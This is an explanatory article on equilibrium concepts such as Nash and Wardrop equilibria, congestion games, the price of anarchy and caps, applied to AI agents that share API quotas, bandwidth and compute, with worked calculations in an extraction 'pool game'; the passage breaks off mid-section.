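# Equilibrium concepts that ignore externalities when AI agents share resources

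## Shared resources, externalities and what an equilibrium claims

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central tool is the equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each participant, in which no participant has a reason to change their choice if the others keep theirs. Equilibria have long been used to forecast traffic on roads, bids in electricity markets and load on communication networks. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that plan and act with little supervision. These agents often share computers, accounts and network links. The usual equilibrium concepts assume that each agent considers only its own payoff and ignores the harm its use of a resource does to the others, which raises the question of when the results of such an analysis can be trusted.

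A *shared resource* is something several agents use, where one agent's use reduces the amount or quality left for the others. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, add that it is very hard to keep anyone out of such a resource. That is true of a fishery, but excluding AI agents is often easy because a server's owner can revoke a key or cap an account in seconds. Depletion still works the same way in both cases.

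One resource that agents share is the quota on an API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe starting 11 coding agents at once on a single key. Three failed because of dropped connections or a server error, each after using about 45,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter text), although the API could have served all 11 one after another. The other eight had happened to stagger their requests. On a simulated server with a limit of 50 requests a minute, a group of five agents all finished their work, but a group of ten all failed, so the harm from extra users depends heavily on how full the resource already is.

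The same happens with bandwidth. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, reported that programs collecting images for AI models had driven up traffic on Wikimedia's servers since early 2024. Bots made up 65% of the most expensive traffic, leaving less capacity for surges of human readers. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulate agents that compete for a small supply of cheap GPU hours (time on the chips that run AI models) and can pay a fee to jump the queue. When some agents take the cheap hours, the others are left with service that is slow or that they cannot afford.

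### Payoffs, best responses and Nash equilibrium

*A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) gives the standard definition of a game. A game consists of a set of agents, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each agent, which assigns a number to every combination of the agents' choices. The definition doesn't require agents to want anything, so a payoff may be the score that a program maximises.

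A *best response* is a choice that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others choose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which every agent's choice is a best response to the rest. In symbols, the combination a\* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative aᵢ open to it,

uᵢ(aᵢ\*, a₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ\*),

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and a₋ᵢ\* stands for the choices of everyone else. The inequality moves one agent and freezes all the others. It makes no comparison with outcomes that several agents could reach by moving together.

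That gap matters as soon as there is an *externality*, an effect of one agent's choice on others' payoffs that does not enter the chooser's own payoff. artint.info's *14.8 Social Impact*, a chapter section from an AI textbook, gives an example with 100 people who can each drive or walk. Driving is worth 10 to the driver and does 100 of damage to the air, which takes 1 from each person. Walking is worth 1 and does no damage. Whatever the other 99 do, a person gains 10 − 1 = 9 by driving and 1 by walking, so the only Nash equilibrium has everybody driving. Each person then ends up with 10 − 100 = −90, whereas each would have had 1 if everybody had walked.

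Economists call a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off a *Pareto improvement*. Moving from 100 drivers to 100 walkers is a large one, but no single person can bring it about. Each driver counts the 1 unit of damage to their own lungs but not the 99 units they do to other people.

### The pool game

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, put language models into a small extraction game that is convenient for working things out by hand. Call it the pool game. Four agents draw on one pool. Each takes an amount x between 0 and 30 units and earns

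x(2.3 − 0.025X),

where X is the total that all four take. The bracket is the value of one unit. It starts at 2.3 when the pool is untouched, and every unit that anyone takes lowers it by 0.025 for everyone. At a total of 92 a unit is worth nothing, and since the four together could take 120, they are able to ruin the pool. Li and colleagues write the general form of such games as x·AP(X) − cx, with AP the average value of a unit and c the private cost of taking it. In the pool game AP is a straight line and c is zero.

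Suppose each of the four agents takes 15 units. The total is 60, a unit is worth 0.8, and each agent earns 12. If one agent then takes 16, the value of a unit drops to 0.775, so that agent earns 12.4 and the other three earn 11.625 each. The agent that took more gains 0.4, the others lose 1.125 in total, and the group loses 0.725 overall.

Nash agents respond to one another, although people sometimes describe them as oblivious. In the pool game, an agent's best choice is 26 units if the other three take 40 in total, but only 16 if they take 60, because each unit is worth less when the pool is more crowded. The agent also accounts for part of its own effect on the pool. The mover in the example gains 0.775 from its new unit and loses 0.375 because its first 15 units are now worth less, for a net gain of 0.4. It ignores the 1.125 that the others lose because of its move.

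When all N agents take equal amounts, each bears only 1/N of the fall in value it causes, as Li and colleagues put it. When the amounts are unequal, an agent's share is its own take divided by the total, so a heavy user bears a larger share of the damage it causes than a light user does. The field's terminology adds to the confusion. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that most authors call an agent "strategic" when it acts on beliefs about what others will do, while some use the word for any agent that attends to the effects of its own actions. A Nash agent is strategic in both senses and still disregards the harm it does to others.

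An *interior solution* is a choice strictly between the limits, here 0 and 30. The marginal gain, meaning the extra payoff from a very small increase, is zero there, since otherwise the agent could raise its payoff by moving slightly up or down. A *corner solution* is a choice at one of the limits. Its marginal gain need not be zero, because the limit may prevent the move that would raise the payoff.

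If the other three agents in the pool game take 20 units in total, the fourth would like 36 but can take only 30. Corner solutions at zero, where an agent uses none of a resource, are just as common in computing. *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* describes users who split a budget across many machines. In equilibrium, a user gets the same marginal value from every machine it bids on and a lower marginal value from each machine it doesn't bid on.

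### Three ways to lose the cost

The cost to others can drop out of the analysis at different points, and the repairs differ accordingly.

In a Nash equilibrium, the agent's payoff contains no term for the 1.125 loss it imposes on the others, so in a single round of play neither perfect information about that loss nor greater capability would make the agent treat them better. That would require changing either the payoffs or what the agent maximises.

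An agent can also treat the total as fixed, the way a shopper treats the price of bread. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017) compare the two cases in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*. In their Nash condition, an agent considering a different choice accounts for how it would shift the population's average. In their Wardrop condition, named after a concept in traffic research, the agent treats the average as fixed while comparing its options. They prove that the distance between the two equilibria is within a bound that shrinks as the population grows, under conditions that include a cap on how much any agent can use. *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* (2018) considers the limit, a continuum of players in which one player's behaviour has no effect on the aggregate.

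The externality persists even when many agents share a resource. As the number of users grows, a smaller share of the damage falls on the agent who caused it. With four equal users, each agent disregards three quarters of the harm it causes, and with a thousand it disregards 99.9%.

Treating the total as fixed is not always a mistake, though. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, study users who bid for capacity on a communication link. If the link's manager sets the price equal to the marginal cost of congestion, and the users take that price as given, their separate choices maximise their total benefit minus the cost of congestion, because the price already charges each user for the congestion they cause others. If users instead anticipate their own influence on the price, this result is no longer guaranteed, and the group can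 end up worse off. A pool with free access has no such price, so new users keep arriving until the revenue only just covers the cost of taking the resource, as Li and colleagues describe for fisheries.

Finally, the analyst can leave the resource out of the model. Agyemang and colleagues observe that common frameworks for running many agents, such as LangChain and AutoGen, treat the API as an unlimited resource. Their 11 agents all worked for the same people, so a conflict of interest cannot explain the agents' failures. Nobody had included the shared quota in the plan. As a remedy, they built a program that sits between the agents and the API, queues requests and retries failed ones, without changing the agents' objectives.

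Academic models make the same omission. Research on strategic classification studies how people alter their data to get a better result from an algorithm. According to *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, existing models largely assume that one person's changes do not affect anyone else. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI development as a whole treats the training environment as something that produces observations but does not respond to the agent. In their hypothetical example, rival booking agents reserve tables they may not need until "fully booked" restaurants stand half empty. The paper argues a position and reports no measurements, but the assumption it describes is easy to recognise in any benchmark that tests one agent at a time.

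The sixteenth unit in the pool game shows how far apart these calculations lie. The other three agents stay at 15 throughout.

| What the calculation counts | Apparent gain from the 16th unit |
|---|---|
| The payoffs of all four agents | −0.725 |
| The agent's own payoff, including its effect on the value of its own units (Nash) | 0.4 |
| The agent's own payoff, with the total treated as fixed at 60 | 0.8 |
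| The agent's own payoff, in a model that omits depletion and values every unit at 2.3 | 2.3 |

Only the top line gives a reason to stop.

### Prediction and advice

An equilibrium can be a forecast or a recommendation. Wright and Leyton-Brown call these two readings descriptive and normative, and note that they often overlap because analysts commonly assume that agents will play rationally. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists prescription and prediction separately and adds another reading, in which the equilibrium is a point where a learning process may settle.

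The prescriptive reading is weaker than it seems. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) speaks of a "viable recommendation". If a third party publicly tells each player what to do, the recommendation is viable when no player who expects the others to comply has an incentive to disobey, which is true exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. This means that people will follow the recommendation, but not necessarily that they will be glad they did.

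In the example of the 100 drivers, "everybody drives" is a correct forecast of what self-interested people will do. It is also the right advice for one person who can't influence the others, because with 99 others driving, that person gets −90 by driving and 1 − 99 = −98 by walking. But it is terrible advice for the city, which sets the conditions for all 100 people and so can compare −90 each if everyone drives with 1 each if everyone walks. The Nash test doesn't include that comparison.

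A developer who installs one policy in 100 agents is in the same position as the city. The inequality that defines a Nash equilibrium covers the case where one agent changes its behavior while the others keep theirs. This developer cannot make such a change, because editing the policy changes all 100 agents. Advice that suits a single driver is therefore wrong for the developer, at least as long as the developer's agents are the only users of the resource.

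*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), a work on agents that can read one another's source code, raises a related objection. Players at a Nash equilibrium already have accurate models of each other, so why not use that understanding to make and reveal commitments, and do better than the equilibrium? This is hard for agents whose code is private or whose owners can swap it after inspection. For other agents the question is a good one, but most research has not taken it up. Samoylenko, in *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, finds that work on language-model agents has largely emphasised Nash-like behaviour.

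Equilibrium forecasts can also be wrong. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) compares models of play with data from human experiments. In 82% of the games, at least one participant chose an action that had zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. A single such choice is enough for a game to be counted, so the figure is evidence against Nash equilibrium as an exact account of behaviour, but much weaker evidence against it as a rough one. It helps explain the interest in concepts that allow for error, such as quantal response equilibrium.

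A separate problem is that learning software may not settle at the equilibrium. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) analyse congestion games with a continuum of users, which have a unique equilibrium and are usually considered well behaved. They prove that standard learning rules can swing around that equilibrium indefinitely, even chaotically, when the agents adjust in large steps, though the agents settle if the steps are small enough. Whether the equilibrium correctly predicts the agents' behaviour therefore depends on the learning algorithm's step size, which is not part of the game's description.

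A failed forecast also makes the advice to a single agent unreliable, because that advice depends on what the others do. If an agent in the pool game is told to take 16 units because the other three will take 60, and they take only 40, it would have been better off taking 10 more. The designer has a different problem, because even a perfect forecast of what the agents will do doesn't measure how good the result is. Someone has to supply that measure separately, as Huang and colleagues do in their formal set-up by defining an objective for the whole system alongside the individual payoffs.

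## How far equilibrium use departs from the best joint use

### Solving the pool game

Suppose one agent in the pool game takes x units while the other three take Y units between them, so that the total X is x + Y. The agent earns x(2.3 − 0.025X), which rises with x until the marginal gain reaches zero:

2.3 − 0.025X − 0.025x = 0.

The first two terms are the value of one more unit. The last term is the agent's own loss, because the extra unit lowers the value of its other x units. Solving for x gives the best response x = 46 − Y/2. For any given total, the condition gives all four agents the same x, so Y = 3x. Substituting this gives x = 46 − 1.5x, so x = 18.4, which is the only Nash equilibrium. The agents take 73.6 units in total, each unit is worth 0.46, and each agent earns 8.46.

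Montero-Porras and colleagues give the same equilibrium, although the agents in their experiment can choose only whole numbers. This restriction makes little difference, since in equilibrium one or two agents take 19 units and the rest take 18.

The best joint use is the total X that maximizes the four agents' combined earnings, X(2.3 − 0.025X). The marginal gain is zero where 2.3 − 0.05X = 0, so X = 46 and each agent takes 11.5. A unit is then worth 1.15 and each agent earns 13.2. In the equilibrium, each agent takes 60% more and earns 36% less.

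In terms of x and Y, the condition for the best joint use is

2.3 − 0.025X − 0.025x − 0.025Y = 0.

The condition for the best joint use differs from the single agent's condition only in the term 0.025Y, where Y is the number of units the other agents hold. This term is the external cost, the total value those units lose for each extra unit an agent takes. At the best joint use, Y is 34.5, so the external cost is 0.8625 per unit. An agent there can gain 0.8625 per unit by taking slightly more, but the other three together lose the same amount.

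Each agent has a strong incentive to use more. If the other three stay at 11.5 units, the fourth agent's best response is 28.75, which raises its payoff from 13.2 to 20.7. The others' payoffs fall to 8.3 each, slightly less than in equilibrium, and the group's total falls from 52.9 to 45.5.

Small overshoots, however, reduce the group's total only slightly. The group earns 52.9 − 0.025(X − 46)², so the loss grows with the square of the distance from 46. If each agent takes 13 units instead of 11.5, the group still gets 98% of the best total. A designer can therefore get most of the benefit without hitting the optimum exactly.

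### More agents on the same pool

Now let N agents share the pool, with the value of a unit falling along the same line as before. The equilibrium condition gives each agent 92/(N + 1) units, and a unit is worth 2.3/(N + 1). Multiplying the total take by the value of a unit gives the group's earnings, 211.6N/(N + 1)². The best possible total is still 52.9, which is a quarter of 211.6, so the equilibrium yields

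4N/(N + 1)²

of the best total. The formula holds for three or more agents. With one or two, the limit of 30 units per agent gets in the way.

| Number of agents | Units each agent takes | Total taken | Value of a unit | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.4 | 73.6 | 0.46 | 64% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 83.6 | 0.21 | 33% |
| 50 | 1.8 | 90.2 | 0.045 | 8% |

With 50 agents, each takes less than 2 units in equilibrium, while the best joint use is 0.92 units each. Someone who inspected a single agent would find nothing wrong with it.

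Agents that treat the total as fixed keep taking more as long as a unit has any value, so they stop only when the total reaches 92. With four or more agents, this eliminates the whole gain from the pool.

A bigger pool doesn't improve the ratio, since neither 2.3 nor 0.025 appears in the formula. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of agents, the best joint use gives each agent the same payoff as before, but the equilibrium payoff falls. For example, the operator might double the number of agents from four to eight and also double the pool's capacity, so that the value of a unit falls half as fast. The best joint use would still give each agent 13.2, but the equilibrium payoff would drop from 8.46 to 5.2.

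### Who counts as a player

In this formula, N is the number of separate decision-makers, which may be much smaller than the number of agents using the resource. If 50 agents belong to five operators, and each operator sets the use of its ten agents to maximise their combined payoff, the game has five players and the equilibrium yields 56% of the best total. If each of the 50 agents optimises alone, the equilibrium yields 8%. A single operator maximising the combined payoff of all 50 would take into account every cost they impose on each other.

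An analyst can't determine the number of players, N, from a server log. Fifty active keys could represent 50 players or one, depending on whose payoff each agent maximises and who can change its policy.

Operators may also have a reason to give up joint control of their own fleets. With five fleets under joint control, each operator earns 5.9. If one operator lets its ten agents optimise separately, the game has 14 players: those ten agents and the four other operators. The ten agents take 61 units between them, and the other operators each cut back from 15.3 units to 6.1. The operator that split its fleet then earns 9.4, while the others earn 0.94 each. If all five split their fleets, each earns 0.81. An operator gains from splitting its fleet only when rivals can see the split and cut back in response. If rivals hold their use constant, it does best to keep its agents under joint control.

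### Congestion games and the potential function

In many systems an agent chooses which resources to use but not how much it uses. The standard model is the *congestion game*, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each agent picks a set of resources, such as the links on a route or the servers for a job. A resource's cost to each user depends only on how many agents use it, and an agent's total cost is the sum over the resources it picks.

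On each of two identical servers, every job takes as many minutes as the server has jobs. Three agents each run one job on the first server, and a fourth agent runs one job on the second. If an agent moves from the first server to the second, its time falls from 3 minutes to 2. The two agents it leaves behind save a minute each, and the agent it joins loses a minute, so the total time falls from 10 minutes to 8.

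Rosenthal found a single quantity, now called the *potential*, that tracks every such move. It is the sum, over all resources, of the costs that each resource's users would face if they arrived one at a time. Before the move, the potential is (1 + 2 + 3) + 1 = 7, and afterwards it is (1 + 2) + (1 + 2) = 6. The drop of 1 is exactly the mover's own gain, and the same equality holds for any move in any congestion game. Agents that move one at a time, and only when they gain, therefore keep lowering the potential until nobody can gain by moving. Every congestion game therefore has a *pure* equilibrium, one in which no agent needs to randomise (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2019, *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*).

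Self-interested agents act as if they were jointly minimising the potential, which differs from total cost because it includes only part of the harm from crowding. According to Piliouras and colleagues, the potential and total cost stay within a factor of two of each other in congestion games with linear costs, which limits how far the agents can depart from the best joint use. The pool game also has a potential, 2.3X − 0.0125(X² + S), where S is the sum of the squares of the agents' takes. The group's earnings are 2.3X − 0.025X². With many small agents, S is close to zero, so the potential includes only about half of the depletion.

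In *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026) model the users of a language model as players in a congestion game. Users can adapt the model by retraining it on their own data, which takes a lot of computing time, or by putting examples in the prompt, which takes much less. Their combined load slows everyone down, but no single user affects it noticeably. The paper proves that equilibrium leads to a single level of congestion, but that this level can respond to changes in surprising ways. For instance, if retraining takes more computing time, congestion can rise at first, before users switch to prompting. The experiments with GPT-2, a small early model, test the formulas for accuracy but not how users respond to congestion.

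### Two roads and the price of anarchy

We can calculate the exact gap between equilibrium use and the best joint use in an example with two roads. Many drivers, each a negligible part of the traffic, must get from one place to another. One road always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes s units, where s is the share of drivers who use it.

The variable road costs less than 1 whenever anyone uses the constant road, so drivers on the constant road would gain by switching. In equilibrium everybody takes the variable road, at a cost of 1 each. If a planner sends a share s along the variable road, the total cost is s² + (1 − s), which is lowest at s = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then have a cost of 1/2 and the other half a cost of 1, so nobody is worse off than in equilibrium. This split is not an equilibrium, because a driver on the constant road could reduce their own cost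 by 1/2 by switching. Switching would also impose a total external cost of 1/2 on the drivers already using the variable road.

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, here 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. This ratio cannot exceed 4/3 in any road network where each road's cost is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, attribute this result to Roughgarden and Tardos. It holds for networks of any size and shape, as long as each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

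The bound depends heavily on how steeply delays rise with use. If the travel time on the variable road is s¹⁰ instead of s, the road stays fast until almost full and then slows abruptly. The average travel time at equilibrium is still 1, but the best joint use reduces it to 0.285, a ratio of about 3.5. Many computing systems behave more like this road, with response times that barely change until a server approaches capacity.

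Typical losses can be much smaller than the bound. In the two-road example, let m be the amount of traffic, and let the cost of the variable road equal the traffic on it. When m is at most 1/2, everyone takes the variable road in both the equilibrium and the optimum, so nothing is lost. The ratio then rises to 4/3 at m = 1, when drivers start to use the constant road, and falls to 1.03 at m = 10. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini describe a similar pattern in studies of Boston, London and New York, where the ratio is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates at intermediate levels, and returns to 1 as traffic becomes heavy. A study of student commuters in Singapore also found a low price of anarchy.

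When individual agents are large enough to affect congestion, the bound for linear costs rises from 4/3 to 5/2. To prove this, let C be the total cost in equilibrium and C\* the lowest total cost. In equilibrium, no agent would gain by switching alone to its part in the optimum, so the agents' costs after these separate switches sum to at least C. For linear costs, that sum is at most (5/3)C\* + (1/3)C, so (2/3)C ≤ (5/3)C\*, and therefore C ≤ (5/2)C\*.

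Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues connect the two bounds by having each agent take part independently with probability p. For p up to 1/4, the bound is 4/3, however many agents there are. It is 5/3 at p = 1/2 and 5/2 at p = 1. This is encouraging for agents that are idle most of the time, but the independence assumption is a serious restriction. Agents that all start at the top of the hour, or that all react to the same news, don't satisfy it.

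### Why the pool game has no such bound

In the pool game, the share of the best total that agents get at equilibrium falls towards zero as more agents join, while in routing with linear costs the loss stays within a fixed factor. One reason is that drivers in routing models choose which road to take but not whether to travel, so total traffic is constant. Agents in the pool game choose how much to take, so ignoring the external cost increases total use as well as distributing it badly.

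The proof of the 5/2 bound also requires that each agent do reasonably well if it alone switches to its part in the optimum. In the pool game with 50 agents at equilibrium, an agent that cuts its take to 0.92 units earns only about 6% of what the same take would earn if every agent had cut back, because the others have already used up most of the value.

The two ratios also differ because the routing ratio compares costs and leaves out the value of the trip, while payoffs in the pool game are net benefits. Suppose each trip in the two-road example is worth 1 to the driver. The net benefit is then 0 in equilibrium and 1/4 at the optimum, so the equilibrium achieves none of the available gain, although its cost is only 4/3 of the optimal cost. The drivers' behavior and the loss of 1/4 are the same under both measures. Similarly, a fixed payment of 100 to each agent in the pool game would raise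 the equilibrium total from 64% to 96% of the best total without changing the agents' behavior or the size of the loss.

Piliouras and colleagues make the related criticism that the 5/2 bound requires each cost formula to have a constant term of zero or more. Their example is a machine that takes 1 second for its first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it has to reset in between, for a cost of 2x − 1 with x users. This cost is positive for any actual number of users, but the bound doesn't apply because the constant is negative. They prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit once such formulas are allowed, even with two agents and two options each. A designer who estimates cost formulas from server data may get negative constants, so the absolute loss, in hours or dollars, is safer to rely on than the ratio.

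### Do the worst cases rest on unstable equilibria?

Piliouras and colleagues also argue that learning agents would leave the equilibria behind the 5/2 bound. This can be checked by hand in a standard example from Christodoulou and Koutsoupias. Three agents are arranged in a circle, and each has two machines, an H and a G. A machine with n users delays each of them by n minutes. An agent can do its job either on its own two machines or on the H machines of both other agents together with the G machine of the next agent in the circle.

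If all three agents use their own machines, each needs 2 minutes, for a total of 6. If all three use the alternative, each H machine has two users and each G machine has one, so each agent needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes, for a total of 15. If only one agent switches back to its own machines, its H machine has three users and its G machine has two, so it still needs 5 minutes. No agent gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and its total time is 5/2 times the optimum.

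This equilibrium is unstable. If one agent switches, which it can do without increasing its own time, one of the others can then cut its time from 5 minutes to 3 by switching too, and the remaining one can cut its time from 6 to 4. Piliouras and colleagues prove that this equilibrium has the highest potential in the game, like a ball balanced on top of a hill. In the standard examples that attain the bound, a broad class of smooth learning rules almost never ends at the bad equilibrium.

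Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, reach a compatible result by a different method. They prove that in any game that reaches the worst-case bound for its class, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and the choice assigned to it in the optimum. They infer, but do not prove, that such games are probably rare, because exact indifference seems to require finely tuned costs. Exact ties may be more common in computing than on roads, however, because operators buy identical machines. Hill and colleagues point out that agents can escape the equilibrium by randomising among equally good choices. Software that moves only when it finds a strict improvement would stay at the 15-minute equilibrium indefinitely.

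The claim does not apply to the 4/3 bound. In the two-road example, drivers in equilibrium are also indifferent, since both roads have a travel time of 1. But if some drivers move to the constant road, the variable road becomes faster, giving them a reason to move back. The equilibrium is therefore inefficient but stable, at least when drivers adjust gradually. Drivers who adjust too abruptly can do even worse than the equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues consider two identical roads where travel time is the p-th power of the road's traffic. They show that under one common learning rule, average travel time approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum as the adjustments grow larger.

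In the pool game, agents also have a clear reason to stay at the wasteful equilibrium. An agent that cuts back alone from 18.4 units to 11.5 loses 14% of its payoff, and with 50 agents the corresponding loss is 24%. The loss from deviating therefore grows as the equilibrium gets more wasteful. In congestion games, by contrast, Hill and colleagues find that severe inefficiency cannot occur when agents would lose a lot by deviating.

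Whether agents reach the pool's equilibrium depends on timing. If they adjust one at a time, or in small steps, they settle at 18.4 units. If all four switch to their best responses at once, each overreacts to the others. Starting from 18 units, they go to 19, then 17.5, then 19.75. The swings keep widening until the limits on use stop their growth, and the agents then alternate between 30 units and 1.

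### The first welfare theorem and economies of AI agents

Self-interested choice doesn't always waste resources. The *first fundamental theorem of welfare economics* gives conditions under which market equilibria are *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This is a weaker standard than the best joint use, which maximises the sum of payoffs. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists the theorem's conditions: markets must cover everything that matters to people, buyers and sellers must take prices as given, and no one's actions may affect others without a price.

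The proof depends on the last condition. Suppose some other allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. That person's new bundle must cost more than the old one, or they would have bought it already, and everyone else's must cost at least as much as before. The new allocation would then cost more than the total value of what the economy can supply at those prices, which is impossible. The first step fails when there is an external effect, because an agent in the pool game is better off when its neighbours take less, without buying anything.

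Perrier extends the theorem to economies in which AI systems trade on people's behalf. It still holds if a price, an assigned right or a rule covers every effect that matters. In one of his examples of failure, an AI service steers its users' attention and preferences without paying for the effect. In that case, he writes, the efficiency conclusion "need not follow", though a particular market may still be efficient. His argument is theoretical and his examples concern persuasion and misinformation, but the same step fails for bandwidth or computing time.

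Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, are more hopeful about one part of the problem, because AI shoppers that compare prices tirelessly could bring real markets closer to the theorem's conditions. The shoppers will misjudge what their owners want, but this won't distort prices if markets are large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Those requirements for the mistakes are hard to meet when agents run on the same few models.

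Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves too fast, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the rest. In every stable equilibrium the fast copiers take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. They call this a "stark failure of the first welfare theorem". This extreme result comes from a stylised model and depends on buyers being unable to identify the harmful machines, since otherwise prices could reflect the difference.

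Hadfield and Koh leave open whether AI agents that search for partners or jobs on people's behalf would crowd one another enough to cancel the savings from lower search costs. The pool game suggests that the answer depends on how many newcomers the savings attract. If taking a unit costs an agent 0.5, four agents earn 5.2 each in equilibrium. Removing that cost raises their payoff to 8.46 each. A fifth agent lowers it to 5.9, and a sixth lowers it to 4.3, so the original four each earn less than they did before the cost was removed.

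## Corner solutions, where limits decide the outcome

The Nash use of 18.4 units in the pool game and the best joint use of 11.5 both came from setting a marginal gain to zero. That method works only if the answer lies between the limits on each agent's choice. Agents on shared computers often run into limits, such as rate limits, spending caps and a minimum of zero. At a limit, an inequality replaces the equation. Depending on where the limit lies, self-interested use can equal the best joint use or be as far from it as the rules allow.

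### The conditions at a limit

Suppose an agent chooses x between 0 and an upper limit k, and let m be its marginal gain at the point it chooses. If that point gives the agent its highest payoff, then

- m ≤ 0 if x = 0;
- m = 0 if x is strictly between 0 and k;
- m ≥ 0 if x = k.

The signs follow from the moves still open, since an agent at zero can only go up and an agent at k can only go down. The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, which bear the names of three mathematicians, combine the cases:

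m = λ − μ, with λ ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0, λ(k − x) = 0 and μx = 0.

Under the last two equations, λ can be positive only at the upper limit and μ only at the lower limit, zero. Economists call λ the *shadow price* of the upper limit, meaning the rate at which the agent's payoff would rise if the limit moved up slightly and nobody else reacted.

Every best choice satisfies these conditions, but a choice that satisfies them is guaranteed to be best only if the payoff is *concave* in the agent's own choice, meaning that no unit adds more than the one before it. Without concavity, a choice that satisfies all the conditions can still be a poor one.

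Tatarenko and Etesami (2025), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex*, study games in which each agent divides a total of one among several options, as it does when it assigns probabilities to them. They note that a program that looks for points where all marginal gains are zero finds only the equilibria strictly inside the limits, if there are any. To fix this, they add a small bonus for spreading choices across options, which moves every equilibrium off the limits and turns it into a quantal response equilibrium.

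### A cap that removes the conflict

Suppose the operator of the pool game lowers each agent's limit from 30 units to 10. If the other three agents take 30 units between them, an agent would maximize its payoff by taking 46 − 15 = 31, so it takes the 10 it is allowed. If the others take less, its payoff-maximizing amount is even higher. Taking 10 is therefore best whatever the others do, and the only Nash equilibrium has all four agents at 10.

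A planner who had to respect the cap would choose the same amounts. At a total of 40, an agent's own marginal gain is 2.3 − 1 − 0.25 = 1.05 per unit and the external cost is 0.025 × 30 = 0.75, so one more unit would still add about 0.3 to the group's earnings. Each agent earns 13, and the group earns 52, which is 98% of the 52.9 it could earn without a cap.

Each agent still ignores an external cost of 0.75 per unit. Counting that cost would reduce the marginal gain from 1.05 to 0.3, but the gain would remain positive, so the agent would stay at the cap.

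This holds for any cap up to 11.5 units, and a cap of exactly 11.5 achieves the full 52.9. With a cap between 11.5 and 18.4, the agents use as much as the cap allows, although the best joint use is still 11.5. A cap above 18.4 does not change the equilibrium.

The right cap depends on how many agents are active. If four more agents join under the cap of 10, all eight take 10 units and each unit is worth 0.3. The group then earns 24, which is 45% of the best total. Without a cap, eight agents would earn 40% of it, so the cap helps little. If instead one of the original four agents goes idle, the other three can take only 30 units in total, and the group earns 46.5 out of a possible 52.9.

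A log that shows every agent at 10 units is also weak evidence of how the agents choose, because selfish agents and agents that maximise the group's earnings would produce the same log.

### A cap that hides the response to a charge

With the cap at 15, every agent takes 15 units in equilibrium, where its marginal gain is 2.3 − 1.5 − 0.375 = 0.425. If the operator charges t for each unit, the marginal gain falls to 0.425 − t, so no agent has a reason to take less as long as t is at most 0.425. If t is higher, each agent takes 18.4 − 8t units, just as it would without a cap.

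| Charge per unit | Units each agent takes without a cap | Units each agent takes with a cap of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 15.2 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 0.8625 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

An operator who tried a charge of 0.4 would see no change in use and might conclude that the agents ignore prices. The charge would collect 6 from each agent, half of what the agent earns. But raising the charge by another 0.2 would cut use by 1.4 units per agent. At 0.4 the cap would still determine use, so the trial would give no information about how the agents respond to prices.

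The operator can test whether a cap binds by lifting it for one agent. With the other three agents at 15 units and no charge, that agent would go to 23.5 units. If it had been at 15 for some other reason, it would stay there.

The floor at zero hides responses in the same way. Suppose a fifth agent considers joining four uncapped agents in equilibrium, where a unit is worth 0.46. Each unit costs the fifth agent 0.60 to use, so it takes nothing. A subsidy of 0.10 per unit leaves it at zero, but one of 0.20 brings it in. Estimates based on small price changes will therefore understate the effect of large ones wherever many agents are at a limit.

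### Opposite corners in a linear game

In the pool game the first units are valuable and later ones less so, which is why both solutions lie between the limits when there is no tight cap. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, use an extraction game without this feature. Two teams of five language-model agents share a pool of 100 units. Each agent takes x units, from 0 to 10, and the game triples whatever remains and divides it equally among the ten. With X as the total taken, an agent earns

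x + 3(100 − X)/10.

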